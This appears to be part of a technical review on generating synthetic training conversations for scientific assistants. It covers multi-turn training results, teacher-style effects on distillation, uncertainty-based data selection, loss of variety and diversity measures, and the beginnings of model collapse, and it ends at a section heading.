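*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem by keeping the question the same. It takes a prompt from AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, and puts related prompts and answers before it, for up to eight user turns in total. A model answers the final prompt twice, once after this conversation and once without it, and GPT-4.1 picks the better answer. A score of 50% means the conversation made no difference. GPT-5 Chat scored 40.2%, so even a strong model usually answered better without the conversation.

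They generated training conversations in much the same way. Each conversation is built from a real user's prompt, called the seed. GPT-4.1 writes paraphrases of the seed or related questions, each independently of the others. A program puts these in a sequence with the seed last, and a model answers every turn. If the seed asks why ice floats, for example, the earlier turns might ask why water expands when it freezes and why lakes freeze from the top.

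This is simpler than self-chat because no simulated user has to read and respond to the answers, and the conversation can't drift. However, no question depends on an earlier answer, so one like the last question in the buffer conversation, about the pH of "yours", could never appear. The test has the same limitation, since its final prompt always makes sense alone. The test measures whether a model still answers well when a conversation precedes the question, which is only part of what a scientific assistant has to do.

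The student was Olmo 3 7B, an open model that had already been through ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the added data also included self-chat, in which the simulated user asked for clarification or changed the instructions. The first two score columns below give the percentage of comparisons that the student's answers won after a conversation. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly.

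| Training | Against its own standalone answers | Against GPT-4's standalone answers | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fine-tuning | 30.1 | 10.0 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| Plus 10,000 TurnWise conversations | 42.9 | 24.1 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| Plus 10,000 TurnWise and self-chat conversations | 41.9 | 20.7 | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| The same mixture, cut to one exchange each | 40.2 | 16.9 | 73.0 | 59.7 |
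| Preference optimisation, no added conversations | 35.0 | 37.4 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| Preference optimisation with 10,000 TurnWise conversations | 41.2 | 39.1 | 81.5 | 68.3 |

Fine-tuning on 10,000 TurnWise conversations raised the main score from 30.1 to 42.9. The student's ordinary AlpacaEval score also rose slightly, from 23.9 to 25.1, so the gain didn't come from the student getting worse at standalone questions, which could in principle raise the main score by itself.

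The results for single exchanges weaken the case for conversations. With every extra turn removed, the mixed data still produced 10.1 of the 11.8 points gained on the main score, and about two-thirds of the gain against GPT-4. Graf and colleagues correctly conclude that extra chat data can't explain all of the improvement, but it seems to explain most of it. Conversations cut to two exchanges did as well as the full ones, scoring 43.5 and 20.7 on the two measures. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise. GPT-4.1 both wrote some of the training answers and judged the results.

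An older result also suggests that a model needs few examples to learn the form of a conversation. *LIMA* (2023) fine-tuned a model on 1,000 single exchanges, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in live conversations. With 30 dialogues added to the training data, the model failed on 1 of 46.

The TurnWise conversations also harmed the student, lowering its MMLU score by 5.3 points and its IFEval score by 4.6. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. It happens when training on new data changes parameters that the model also needs for its old skills. The conversational form doesn't seem to be the cause, because the single exchanges lowered the MMLU score even more.

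Preference optimisation avoided most of this loss. Graf and colleagues made pairs with GPT-4.1's answer as the better one and GPT-3.5 Turbo's as the worse, and similar pairs from a large and a small Qwen 3 model. Adding 10,000 conversations raised the main score from 35.0 to 41.2 and left MMLU unchanged. They recommend preference optimisation because it depends less on the absolute quality of the answers, and suggest a stronger teacher as the alternative.

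The two methods also differed in their training data. For fine-tuning, Graf and colleagues continued training on the new conversations, but for preference optimisation they mixed the new conversations into Olmo's full set of preference data. The old data may have helped preserve the model's existing skills. If so, mixing old examples into the fine-tuning data might also preserve them.

### The same comparison on medical material

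TurnWise used general chat, and evidence on scientific content is thinner. *CollabSciReM* had uneven results, but it trained all its students on conversations, so they can't be compared with students trained on other formats. The closest equivalent is a medical study, *Dialogue is Better Than Monologue* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). It had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each of 10,200 exam questions and 12,000 articles as a conversation between a doctor and a patient, with instructions to keep all the information and add none. It then trained two 3-billion-parameter students, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen, on either the original material or the conversations, with the loss on the doctor's turns only.

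The test gives a model a patient's background, a question and its correct answer. The model has to put sentences of evidence in the order that leads to the answer and leave out irrelevant ones. The table shows the percentage of sentences in the right position, averaged over both students and three amounts of irrelevant material.

| Training data | Basic cases | Advanced cases | Hardest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
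| None | 31.0 | 20.4 | 23.8 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 16.9 | 12.3 | 14.5 |
| The same questions as conversations | 36.4 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Articles | 34.9 | 27.1 | 28.0 |
| The same articles as conversations | 36.7 | 29.6 | 29.4 |

Students trained on the conversations scored 13 to 20 points higher than students trained on the multiple-choice questions, but much of that gap is because the second group did far worse than students with no extra training. Learning to give a short exam answer probably made that group worse at writing an ordered list, just as MetaMath made TutorChat's student unusable for other purposes.

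The medical articles are a better control. Training on conversations rewritten from them raised scores by only 1.5 to 2.5 points over training on the articles. Of the two small student models, Llama accounted for nearly all of this gain, improving by 2.7 to 4.6 points, while Qwen's scores changed by less than a point in either direction.

The conversations may not have been very good examples of questioning. In one that Liu and colleagues publish, a pregnant patient says that she has had burning when she urinates "for the past day". The doctor briefly acknowledges this, then asks how long it has been going on. The doctor later reads out the examination results and names the drug without explaining why it is the right one. The test also doesn't measure questioning, because the model receives all the evidence at the start.

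Extra turns may add little when the student already has everything it needs. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers instead of showing it answers to copy. One version of the model had a single attempt at each problem. The others tried again after each wrong answer, told only that it was wrong or badly formatted. The versions trained with repeated attempts had no clear advantage even when the test allowed eight attempts, and they were usually worse on the first attempt. Giving a smaller reward for later successes reduced this first-attempt loss.

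A reply of only "wrong" contains almost no information. The hints in *K2-Horizon*'s dialogues contain more, and a patient's answers contain facts the model could not work out. Conversations should be most useful in training when each turn supplies something new, as in a medical consultation. No experiment described here tests this directly. A direct test would train some student models on scientific conversations and others on the same facts as single questions, then have both groups question someone who holds back information.

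### When a stronger teacher makes the student worse

Even good conversations can be poor training data for a particular student. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) points out that a tutor trained on synthetic dialogues never learns from its own turns. In use, the student has to continue from its own earlier answers instead of the teacher's, including mistakes the teacher would not have made, and it has had no practice at this. This mismatch is called exposure bias.

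A teacher's style can also harm a student. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on programming solutions written by the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. The student's score on OJBench, a set of competition programming problems, fell from 18.8 to 8.7.

They argue that much of the student's training went into imitating the teacher's style. Suppose the student would begin with "Okay, let's see" and the teacher begins with "We need to". If the student gives the teacher's first word a probability of 0.01, that word adds as much to the loss as six or seven tokens of the solution that the student gives a probability of 0.5 each. Training then changes the student's parameters to copy a phrase that doesn't help solve the problem.

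Their remedy, TESSY, has the two models write each solution together. If $P_T$ and $P_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the next token $y_i$, the aim is

$$y_i \sim \begin{cases} P_T & \text{if the token helps to solve the problem} \\ P_S & \text{if the token is a matter of style} \end{cases}$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. The student writes up to 20 tokens. A small classifier finds where the stylistic phrase ends and discards the rest.
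2. The teacher continues for up to 20 tokens. A second classifier discards everything from the first stylistic token onwards.
3. The models keep alternating until the reasoning is finished. If a classifier finds nothing to discard, the same model continues.
4. The student writes the final answer alone.

On the earlier question about the ketone and the ester, the student might write "Okay, let's see", and the teacher might add that sodium borohydride reduces the ketone much faster than the ester. The student would then continue with "But wait". In the actual programming data, the teacher wrote about 78% of the tokens.

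Huang and colleagues compared TESSY with other ways of producing 80,000 training examples from the same set of problems. In self-distillation, the student sees the teacher's answer and writes its own solution. In rejection sampling, the student writes five solutions and the teacher picks the best. LiveCodeBench-Pro is another programming test, and GPQA Diamond measures the effect on science questions.

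| Training data for Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 18.8 | 60.2 |
| Teacher's solutions | 22.1 | 8.7 | 55.8 |
| Half teacher's, half student's | 22.0 | 11.9 | 57.4 |
| Self-distillation | 19.3 | 14.2 | 60.6 |
| Rejection sampling | 26.1 | 18.3 | 60.6 |
| TESSY | 36.7 | 25.4 | 59.3 |

TESSY turned a loss of 10 points on OJBench into a gain of nearly 7. Simpler remedies did not work. When the researchers gave the teacher a sample of the student's writing to imitate, training on the result still severely harmed the student. Training only a small set of added parameters, which many developers expect to protect old skills, harmed it even more than training the whole model. When the teacher wrote the final answers in TESSY's data, scores on the two programming tests fell by 12 to 14 points.

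Style may not be the whole explanation, because the teacher's solutions were also about 7,600 tokens longer on average than TESSY's. With a 40,000-token limit, the teacher did worse on OJBench than the two models writing together, and it did slightly better only when the limit rose to 64,000. A student that learned to reason at the teacher's length could often have run out of tokens in its own test, which also had a 40,000-token limit.

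The harm also depends on the student. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a weaker reasoning model, improved from 5.8 to 11.4 on OJBench after training on the teacher's solutions, and TESSY added only another point. Huang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-8B had more ability to lose because its developers had already trained it more thoroughly. The teacher's model family matters too. With a larger Qwen3 model as the teacher, TESSY scored only about one point higher than the teacher's solutions alone, compared with nearly 17 points higher with GPT-OSS as the teacher.

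### From code to scientific dialogue

Huang and colleagues also ran a small science experiment with 3,000 questions in physics, chemistry and biology, keeping only solutions with correct final answers. Training on the teacher's solutions lowered Qwen3-8B's GPQA Diamond score by 5.1 points, while training on TESSY's raised it by 2.7. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so these changes amount to about ten and five questions. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who relies on the checks in the previous section, because the student got worse even though all the teacher's solutions it trained on had the right final answer.

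These were single questions with long reasoning, and conversations may give a different result. Many of the students in earlier sections started with much less previous training, so they had less learned behavior to disrupt and more room to improve. EMSDialog's students came from the same model family as their teacher. A conversation about a textbook chapter can also contain facts that are new to the student, and learning them may be worth some loss of performance elsewhere.

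Separating style from substance is also harder in a conversation. TESSY's classifiers learned from examples that count "I think", "well" and other expressions of hesitation or attitude as style. That is mostly harmless in a programming solution. In a scientific conversation, however, "I think" may indicate that the evidence is weak, and a tutor's tone is part of what the student model is supposed to learn. If the student model wrote those words itself, it would keep the habits the developer wanted to change.

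A developer can test for the problem by training on a small sample and measuring old skills as well as new ones. But an early drop in scores doesn't prove that the data are bad. With TESSY's data, Qwen3-8B's programming scores fell at first, recovered by the third pass through the data and then rose.

### Letting the student's weaknesses guide the teacher

Another way to suit the data to the student is to change the questions. In most of the projects described so far, the developer generated the whole dataset before training began, whether or not the student needed it. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, generated it in rounds:

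1. The student answers a collection of existing questions.
2. A program scores how uncertain the student was about each answer and selects the 1,000 with the highest scores.
3. The teacher, usually GPT-4o, writes a new question based on each selected one and solves it.
4. The researchers add these examples to those from earlier rounds and train a fresh copy of the student on all of them. The next round starts with this copy.

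The score is the student's average loss on its own answer. If $x$ is the question and $\hat{y}$ is an answer of $n$ tokens,

$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p_\theta\left(\hat{y}_j \mid x, \hat{y}_1, \ldots, \hat{y}_{j-1}\right)$$

An answer scores 0.11 if the student gave every token a probability of 0.9, and 0.51 if it gave every token a probability of 0.6. The question with the higher score would be selected first. The student's answers are used only to choose questions and never enter the training data, so this is still teaching by a stronger model rather than self-training.

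Kessler and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of mathematics and logic problem, using a different student with 7 or 8 billion parameters for each. They compared it with choosing questions at random, which amounts to generating everything in advance. For the same number of training examples, selecting by uncertainty usually produced a better student. Random choice needed 33% to 100% more examples to match the best selection method on each kind of problem.

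An LLM judge was less reliable at identifying what the student needed. It was also more expensive, because the teacher had to answer each question itself and then grade both answers. Kessler and colleagues conclude that the money is better spent on more examples. Choosing only questions that the student got wrong worked well on three of the four kinds of problem but did worse than random choice on GSM8K.

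The method works because new questions resemble the old ones in difficulty on average. A difficult question often led to an easy new one, but a set of difficult questions produced a more difficult set of new ones. With 10,000 examples, the GSM8K student reached 80.6%, about the same as an earlier project that trained the same model on 1.8 million examples.

This study did not involve generated conversations, but the same idea could apply to them. A developer could have the student answer a question about each textbook chapter or reaction record, then generate more conversations from the sources where its answers were most uncertain. The main difficulty is that the student's hardest topics may also be hard for the teacher. GPT-4o solved at least 92% of the problems in the three sets for which it was the teacher, so Kessler and colleagues could assume that its solutions were correct. On research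 questions, selecting sources by the student's uncertainty could concentrate the training data on the topics where the teacher makes the most mistakes.

Selecting questions by uncertainty also misses confident errors. If a student model confidently answers that sodium borohydride reduces esters as easily as ketones, the wrong answer will get a low uncertainty score, and the program will select other questions instead. Checking answers against a reference would catch the mistake, but many scientific questions have no reference answer.

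## Loss of variety in generated conversations

Choosing sources to suit the student achieves little if the teacher writes much the same conversation about each source. This happens easily because a developer may send the teacher the same prompt thousands of times, and the teacher writes each conversation without seeing the others. If the teacher has a 60% chance of opening with a question about what the user already knows, about 60,000 of 100,000 conversations will open that way. Researchers call this lack of variety homogeneity.

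### Why generated conversations resemble each other

Pre-training makes common phrasings likely, and later training can make them likelier still. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite evidence that people who rate answers prefer typical ones even when the alternatives are equally correct. If developers train a model on such ratings, the ideal result has this form:

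$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model's probability of answer $y$ before this training, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ limits how far the model can move. Suppose the raters' preference for typical answers adds $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ to the reward. The exponential then contributes a second factor of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so training squares the old probabilities and rescales them. Three equally good openings with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 end up with probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

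Models usually still produce rare answers, but a developer won't see many of them. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river. The models also produced 36 other comparisons, mostly in responses that listed several. Time was one of the least varied of the study's 12 topics, so this result is close to the worst case.

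Conversations can also repeat the same kind of move from turn to turn. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, labelled the moves in each message of emotional-support chats, such as giving advice or asking a question. Models repeated a move in their next message 50–56% of the time, compared with 27% for people. These were older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2), so current models may do better.

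Some conversational moves hardly appear in generated conversations. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang et al., 2026) compared ten collections of counselling conversations. Human peer supporters talked about their own experience in 11.9% of their turns, compared with 0.1% or less in four published synthetic collections. Part of this difference comes from the prompts, some of which specified formal therapy, where a counsellor would say less about themselves.

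Generated conversations can also lose students' misconceptions. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) gave seven models particular misconceptions to act out. The simulated students abandoned them at high and nearly equal rates whatever feedback they received, including feedback that did not address the misconception. More varied errors aren't necessarily realistic, either. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), the models' errors were more varied on problems that students struggled with, but less like the students' real errors.

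### Wording, meaning and task

Student questions can vary in their wording, in what they ask, or in the kind of scientific work they call for, such as explaining, calculating or designing an experiment. Different measures detect different kinds of variety.

Self-BLEU measures overlap in wording. For each text, a program finds the share $p_n$ of its $n$-word sequences that also occur in the other texts, then combines the shares for sequences of up to $N$ words:

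$$\text{BLEU}_i = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N\right)^{1/N}$$

Self-BLEU is the average over all the texts, so a high score means little variety. (The full formula also penalises texts that are shorter than the ones they are compared with.)

Embedding similarity is meant to capture meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, $e_i$, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The score is the average cosine between pairs:

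$$\cos(e_i, e_j) = \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i \rVert\,\lVert e_j \rVert}$$

The collision rate is the chance that two independently drawn texts are the same, where "the same" can mean identical wording, the same question or the same type of task. If option $a$ has probability $p_a$, the rate is

$$C = \sum_a p_a^2$$

The three openings above had a collision rate of 0.46 before training on the ratings and 0.65 afterwards. Skobelev and colleagues divide a model's collision rate by the rate for the people it should resemble. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as those people, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices.

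Here are three invented sets of student questions:

- *Set A.* "Why does ice float on water?", "How can frozen water stay afloat?", "What keeps an iceberg from sinking?"
- *Set B.* "Why does ice float on water?", "Why does oil float on water?", "Why does ice melt in water?"
- *Set C.* "Why does ice float on water?", "What fraction of an iceberg is submerged?", "How could I measure the density of ice?"

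The table's Self-BLEU scores use single words and word pairs. In the question about oil, five of its six words and three of its five word pairs occur elsewhere in Set B, so its score is $\sqrt{5/6 \times 3/5} = 0.71$. The other two questions score 0.89 and 0.52, and the average of all three is also 0.71.

| Set | Self-BLEU | Pairs that ask the same question | Pairs that call for the same type of task |
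|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| B | 0.71 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Set A contains one question worded three ways, yet it gets the same perfect score as Set C because no two of the wordings share a pair of words. Set B looks repetitive, although its questions need different answers. A developer who used Self-BLEU alone would keep Set A and discard Set B.

Embedding similarity would probably recognise the paraphrases in Set A, but it also rates texts that answer the same prompt as similar even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, a level that earlier research had treated as a sign of convergence. A standard embedding-based measure did not detect the repeated moves that Zhan and colleagues found, and gave people and models almost the same score.

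Rios-Sialer (2026) argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that diversity has meaning only after someone specifies which differences matter. For a scientific assistant, that means labelling the topics, tasks and mistakes in the conversations, which takes more work than running a program over the text.

### How variety in the data affects the student

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, tested how the diversity of generated data affects models trained on it. They made seven datasets of 32,291 question-and-answer pairs each for answering questions about long stories, and seven datasets of 30,000 stories each for completing five-sentence stories. They lowered the diversity of the questions by replacing some with paraphrases of others, and controlled the diversity of the stories by changing the number of starting topics. They then fine-tuned models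 with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on these datasets and measured their loss on text written by people.

Models trained on more diverse data generally had a lower loss on both tasks. But models trained on real data always did better, even when the generated stories were more diverse than the real ones. The generated stories also differed from the real ones in other ways, including length. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of this difference, rose from 2.45 for the least diverse stories to 3.02 for the most diverse, so some of the added variety was variety that real stories don't have. For the questions, the divergence never exceeded 0.012.

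Zhu and colleagues added generated data to a small amount of real data. When they started with 2,204 real question-and-answer pairs, adding generated pairs usually helped, but the 1-billion-parameter model got worse when generated pairs made up about 80% of the total. Less diverse generated pairs helped that model more. With 2,000 real stories, the loss rose as the share of generated stories grew. The researchers recommend moderate diversity for fields with little labelled data, but the best amount depended on the task and the model. Their diversity score counted distinct five-word sequences, so it couldn't distinguish new ideas from new wording.

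Skobelev and colleagues got a more hopeful result when they fine-tuned four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question. Before fine-tuning, three of the models were too uniform, with median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 training examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey.

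Training on small amounts of data could at first move a model away from the human level of variety. The fourth model started close to that level, but early in training its ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before recovering. On programming problems, two models started out too uniform and two too varied, and training on people's solutions moved all four closer to the human level.

They also proved a limit on how far a model's variety can be from its target's. If $p$ is the target distribution and $q$ the model's, then

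$$|C(p) - C(q)| \leq \sqrt{\text{KL}(p \parallel q)}$$

The KL divergence is the average extra loss per answer, compared with a model that matches the target perfectly. If it is 0.01, the two collision rates can differ by at most 0.1. The limit is less useful for long answers. An extra loss of 0.01 per token adds up to 3 over a 300-token reply, which gives a limit of 1.7. That limit adds no information, because collision rates lie between 0 and 1 and so can never differ by more than 1.

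These results don't contradict Zhu and colleagues', because in both cases the student's variety moved towards that of its training data. This is a problem for a developer whose data all come from one teacher, because training on more of that teacher's conversations should make the student copy its narrow range more closely. Neither paper tested this with scientific conversations.

### New wording for the same tasks

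In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could match the variety of human teaching material. They compared model-written mathematics problems with 1,477 problems from a school curriculum, and model-written essay comments with 3,021 comments by experienced teachers. They removed unacceptable outputs before measuring variety.

The researchers also tried to increase variety. One prompt asked for 20 possible answers with a probability for each, and another asked for 20 that reflected diverse instructional values. Separately, they trained two small models on part of the human material. The table shows some results for the mathematics problems. For the middle column, the researchers replaced names, variables and numbers with labels, so that changing "3 apples" to "7 apples" would not count as variety.

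| Writer of the problems | Self-BLEU | Self-BLEU with labels | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.2, asked for 20 with probabilities | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, asked for 20 with probabilities | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned on human problems | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.57 |

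By these measures, the new prompt nearly solved the problem for Gemini, whose embedding similarity fell to the human level. The types of task changed much less. About 49% of the human problems required students to compute something, compared with 81% of the models' problems under the ordinary prompt and 64% under the diversity prompts. Problems that involved analysing someone's reasoning or connecting two representations each made up less than 1% of the models' problems, and the diversity prompts hardly changed those shares.

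Fine-tuning on human problems did not make the generated problems more varied either. Computing and constructing, such as drawing a graph, still accounted for 96% of the acceptable problems. Fine-tuning also made the models ask too many questions when commenting on essays. Questions appeared in 41.5% of their comments, compared with 27% in the human training data, and many were stock phrases such as "Why is this relevant?" Only about 75% of the comments were acceptable.

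Matching the spread of answers to a multiple-choice question is much easier than learning when to set an unusual problem, which helps explain the apparent conflict with the survey results. Tan and colleagues also had less data, with half of the 20 curriculum units for training, and they tested the models on new units. The comparison is also a little unfair to the models, because curriculum writers can look at the problems already in a unit and add something different, while a model under the ordinary prompt wrote each problem separately.

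### Sampling keywords and tasks

A developer can avoid leaving the topic and task to the teacher by choosing them at random. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SciLitLLM*, did this to make training examples about reading scientific papers:

1. They collected dozens of high-impact papers in a field and counted how often each word appeared.
2. They listed types of task from existing scientific datasets.
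3. For each example, a program drew 20 keywords according to their frequency, along with one type of task.
4. GPT-4o wrote a scientific passage containing the keywords, then a question and answer of the chosen type.
5. A program removed near-duplicates, and another model scored the rest for qualities such as clarity and correctness.

This left 93,894 examples. The sampling gives uncommon topics a much better chance of appearing. Each prompt uses 20 random keywords, so a keyword that comes up once in 1,000 draws would appear in about 2% of prompts, or roughly 2,000 out of 100,000. A topic that the collected papers never mention would still be missing. The passages also lack grounding, because GPT-4o invents them along with the questions, and nothing ensures that they are true.

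Adding the examples to general instructions raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 47.1 to 50.2 on SciAssess, a test covering several sciences, and from 51.2 to 54.8 on the SciRIFF test. Adding Wadden and colleagues' expert-labelled SciRIFF data instead raised the SciRIFF score to 56.7 but slightly lowered the SciAssess score, and using both gave the best results. But Li and colleagues did not train a model on examples made without the keywords, so the gain may have come simply from having more scientific examples.

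Choosing the task type at random is probably the more valuable half of the method. It addresses the weakness that Tan and colleagues found, because a developer who wants 10% of conversations to be about finding an error can request that proportion.

### Personas, plans and sources

Varied personas are a common remedy, and UltraChat and TutorChat both used them. *LLM-Driven Multi-Turn Task-Oriented Dialogue Synthesis for Realistic Reasoning* (2026) measured their effect on topics by adding components to the prompt one at a time. User identities and planned sequences of actions both increased variety, and with every component included, more than 70% of the dialogues had a unique topic. This result does not show whether the speakers behaved differently once the conversation began.

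Gong and colleagues' results suggest that prompting changes the overall course of a conversation more effectively than its individual turns. They sorted conversations into five patterns according to how the patient's distress changed. With an ordinary prompt, 42% of GPT-4o's conversations followed the most common pattern. A prompt asking for more variety reduced this to 36%, closer to the 30% in real conversations. But when they asked for a better balance of counselling strategies, a measure of evenness rose only from 0.62 to 0.64, compared with 0.89 for people.

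Using separate model instances for the two speakers did not add variety. With basic prompts, 57% of two-instance conversations stayed equally positive or negative throughout, compared with 17% when one instance wrote both speakers. Two synthetic collections that started from detailed plans or real requests for help covered the five patterns more evenly. Real source material may therefore add more variety than a second model instance.

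In *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson had a small model plan the sequence of moves before a language model wrote the words. They trained the planner on 2,500 real mathematics tutoring conversations with labelled moves. It chooses each plan with probability proportional to its realism score. Given two plans that score 3 and 1, it picks the second a quarter of the time, whereas a planner trained only to maximise the score would learn to avoid that plan.

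Coverage measures how much of the range of real conversations a method reproduces. Unused real conversations had a coverage of 0.96. GPT-5.6 Terra reached 0.09 without a plan, even with example conversations and a realistic scenario in the prompt. It reached 0.57 with the planner, but only 0.17 with a planner that maximised the same planning score. The scoring methods described earlier may therefore reduce variety, because a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring conversations may keep many versions of one good conversation.

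The 0.57 may make the method look better than it is, since Asthana and colleagues measured the planned moves without checking that the finished text followed them. The method also needs thousands of labelled conversations between people, which most scientific fields don't have.

### Several teachers

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested whether using several teacher models helps. They took about 15,000 general questions with human answers and had either one Llama model or four models from different developers write new answers. They fine-tuned Llama models on each set of answers.

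The researchers measured the original Llama's perplexity on the students' answers to see how much the answers had changed. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so predictable text has a low value. For the 8-billion-parameter student, it was 1.26 after training on answers from one teacher, 1.38 after training on answers from four teachers, and 2.68 after training on answers from people. Using four teachers instead of one therefore closed less than a tenth of the gap with human-written training data. For a 70-billion-parameter student with the largest teachers, it closed about a fifth.

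Even this small gain may not come from using more than one teacher. The single teacher was always a Llama model, like the student, so its answers were bound to be predictable to the student. A single teacher from another family would have been a fairer comparison.

Different teachers can also produce the same ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended questions. The 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute how much of this similarity is real convergence, because answers to one question naturally resemble each other. But their own 15 models, from three companies, still mostly used the river. Using several teachers should add variety in style, and perhaps in mistakes, but a developer can't count on it for unusual topics.

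### The cost to a scientific assistant

The most direct risk is that the assistant handles common situations well and fails in unusual ones. Asthana and colleagues found some evidence of this when they trained simple classifiers on synthetic tutoring conversations to predict whether a real student's confusion had been resolved. On a scale where 1 is perfect, classifiers trained on GPT-5.6 Terra's unplanned conversations scored 0.50, compared with 0.65 for the more varied planned ones and 0.79 for real ones. The researchers did not train a chat assistant on the data. TutorChat's mixed sample, which did well on most measures, is more direct evidence, but its dialogues differed in other ways besides variety.

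A tutor could also learn bad habits from simulated students who give up their misconceptions too easily. If any reply seems to work, training on these conversations won't teach the tutor to find out what the student believes. Nobody has measured this effect on a trained tutor. In Zhan and colleagues' data on emotional-support conversations, people were less willing to return to models that repeated the same moves more often, although the correlation was weak (−0.29).

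An assistant that always suggests the same reasonable research method may serve each user well while steering many laboratories towards the same design, with the same blind spots. Skobelev and colleagues cite studies in which people who used AI wrote more similar stories and had less distinct ideas. No one has yet measured whether scientists who share an assistant also converge on the same methods.

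## Repeated training on a model's own output

A student model trained on a narrow set of conversations will tend to write narrow conversations too. If a developer then uses that student as the next teacher, the new student can learn only from the variety left in the first student's conversations. Over many generations, most of the original variety can disappear, which is the simplest form of model collapse.

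### How variety shrinks

The effect appears even in a model with only two parameters, the mean and variance of a Gaussian (a bell curve). The first model estimates both from $n$ real values and generates $n$ new ones. Each later model does the same with the values generated by the model before it.

The usual method, maximum likelihood, chooses the parameters that make the observed values most probable. Its estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean $\bar{x}$:

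$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j - \bar{x})^2$$

This is slightly too small on average, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true mean $\mu$. For any sample,

$$\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2 = \sum_j (x_j-\bar{x})^2 + n(\bar{x}-\mu)^2$$

The left side averages $n\sigma^2$. The last term averages $\sigma^2$, because the mean of $n$ values has variance $\sigma^2/n$. That leaves $(n-1)\sigma^2$ for the middle term, and dividing by $n$ gives the expected change per generation:

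$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma_{t+1}^2 \mid \sigma_t^2\right] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma_t^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma_t^2\right] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t \sigma_0^2$$

With $n = 100$, the variance is expected to fall by 1% in one generation and about 10% in ten. After 100 generations, about 37% of it is left.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the bias, but the variance still shrinks in a typical run. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and a 20% fall followed by a 20% rise leaves 96% of the original. With $n = 100$, the median run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations. The average over all runs stays at 100% only because the variance has grown in a minority of them. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that with a fixed sample size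 the variance goes to zero with probability 1, even with the unbiased estimate.

Larger samples slow the loss of variance, and samples that grow quickly enough can stop it. If the sample size starts at 100 and doubles every generation, the expected variance never falls below about 98% of the original. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves more generally that collapse occurs in these simple models unless the data grow fast enough or the developer keeps the old data.

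Topics disappear in a similar way. Suppose one chemistry conversation in 1,000 is about photochemistry, and a teacher writes 1,000 conversations. There is a 37% chance that none of them is about photochemistry. A model that copied the frequencies exactly would then give the topic a probability of zero, and no later generation could recover it.

Neural networks don't copy frequencies exactly, which introduces two more kinds of error. A network may be unable to represent the true distribution, or training may fail to find the best parameters. Either error can make the network assign some probability to text that nobody would write, so later models can produce text unlike anything in the original data, as well as lose parts of that data.

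### The original language-model experiment

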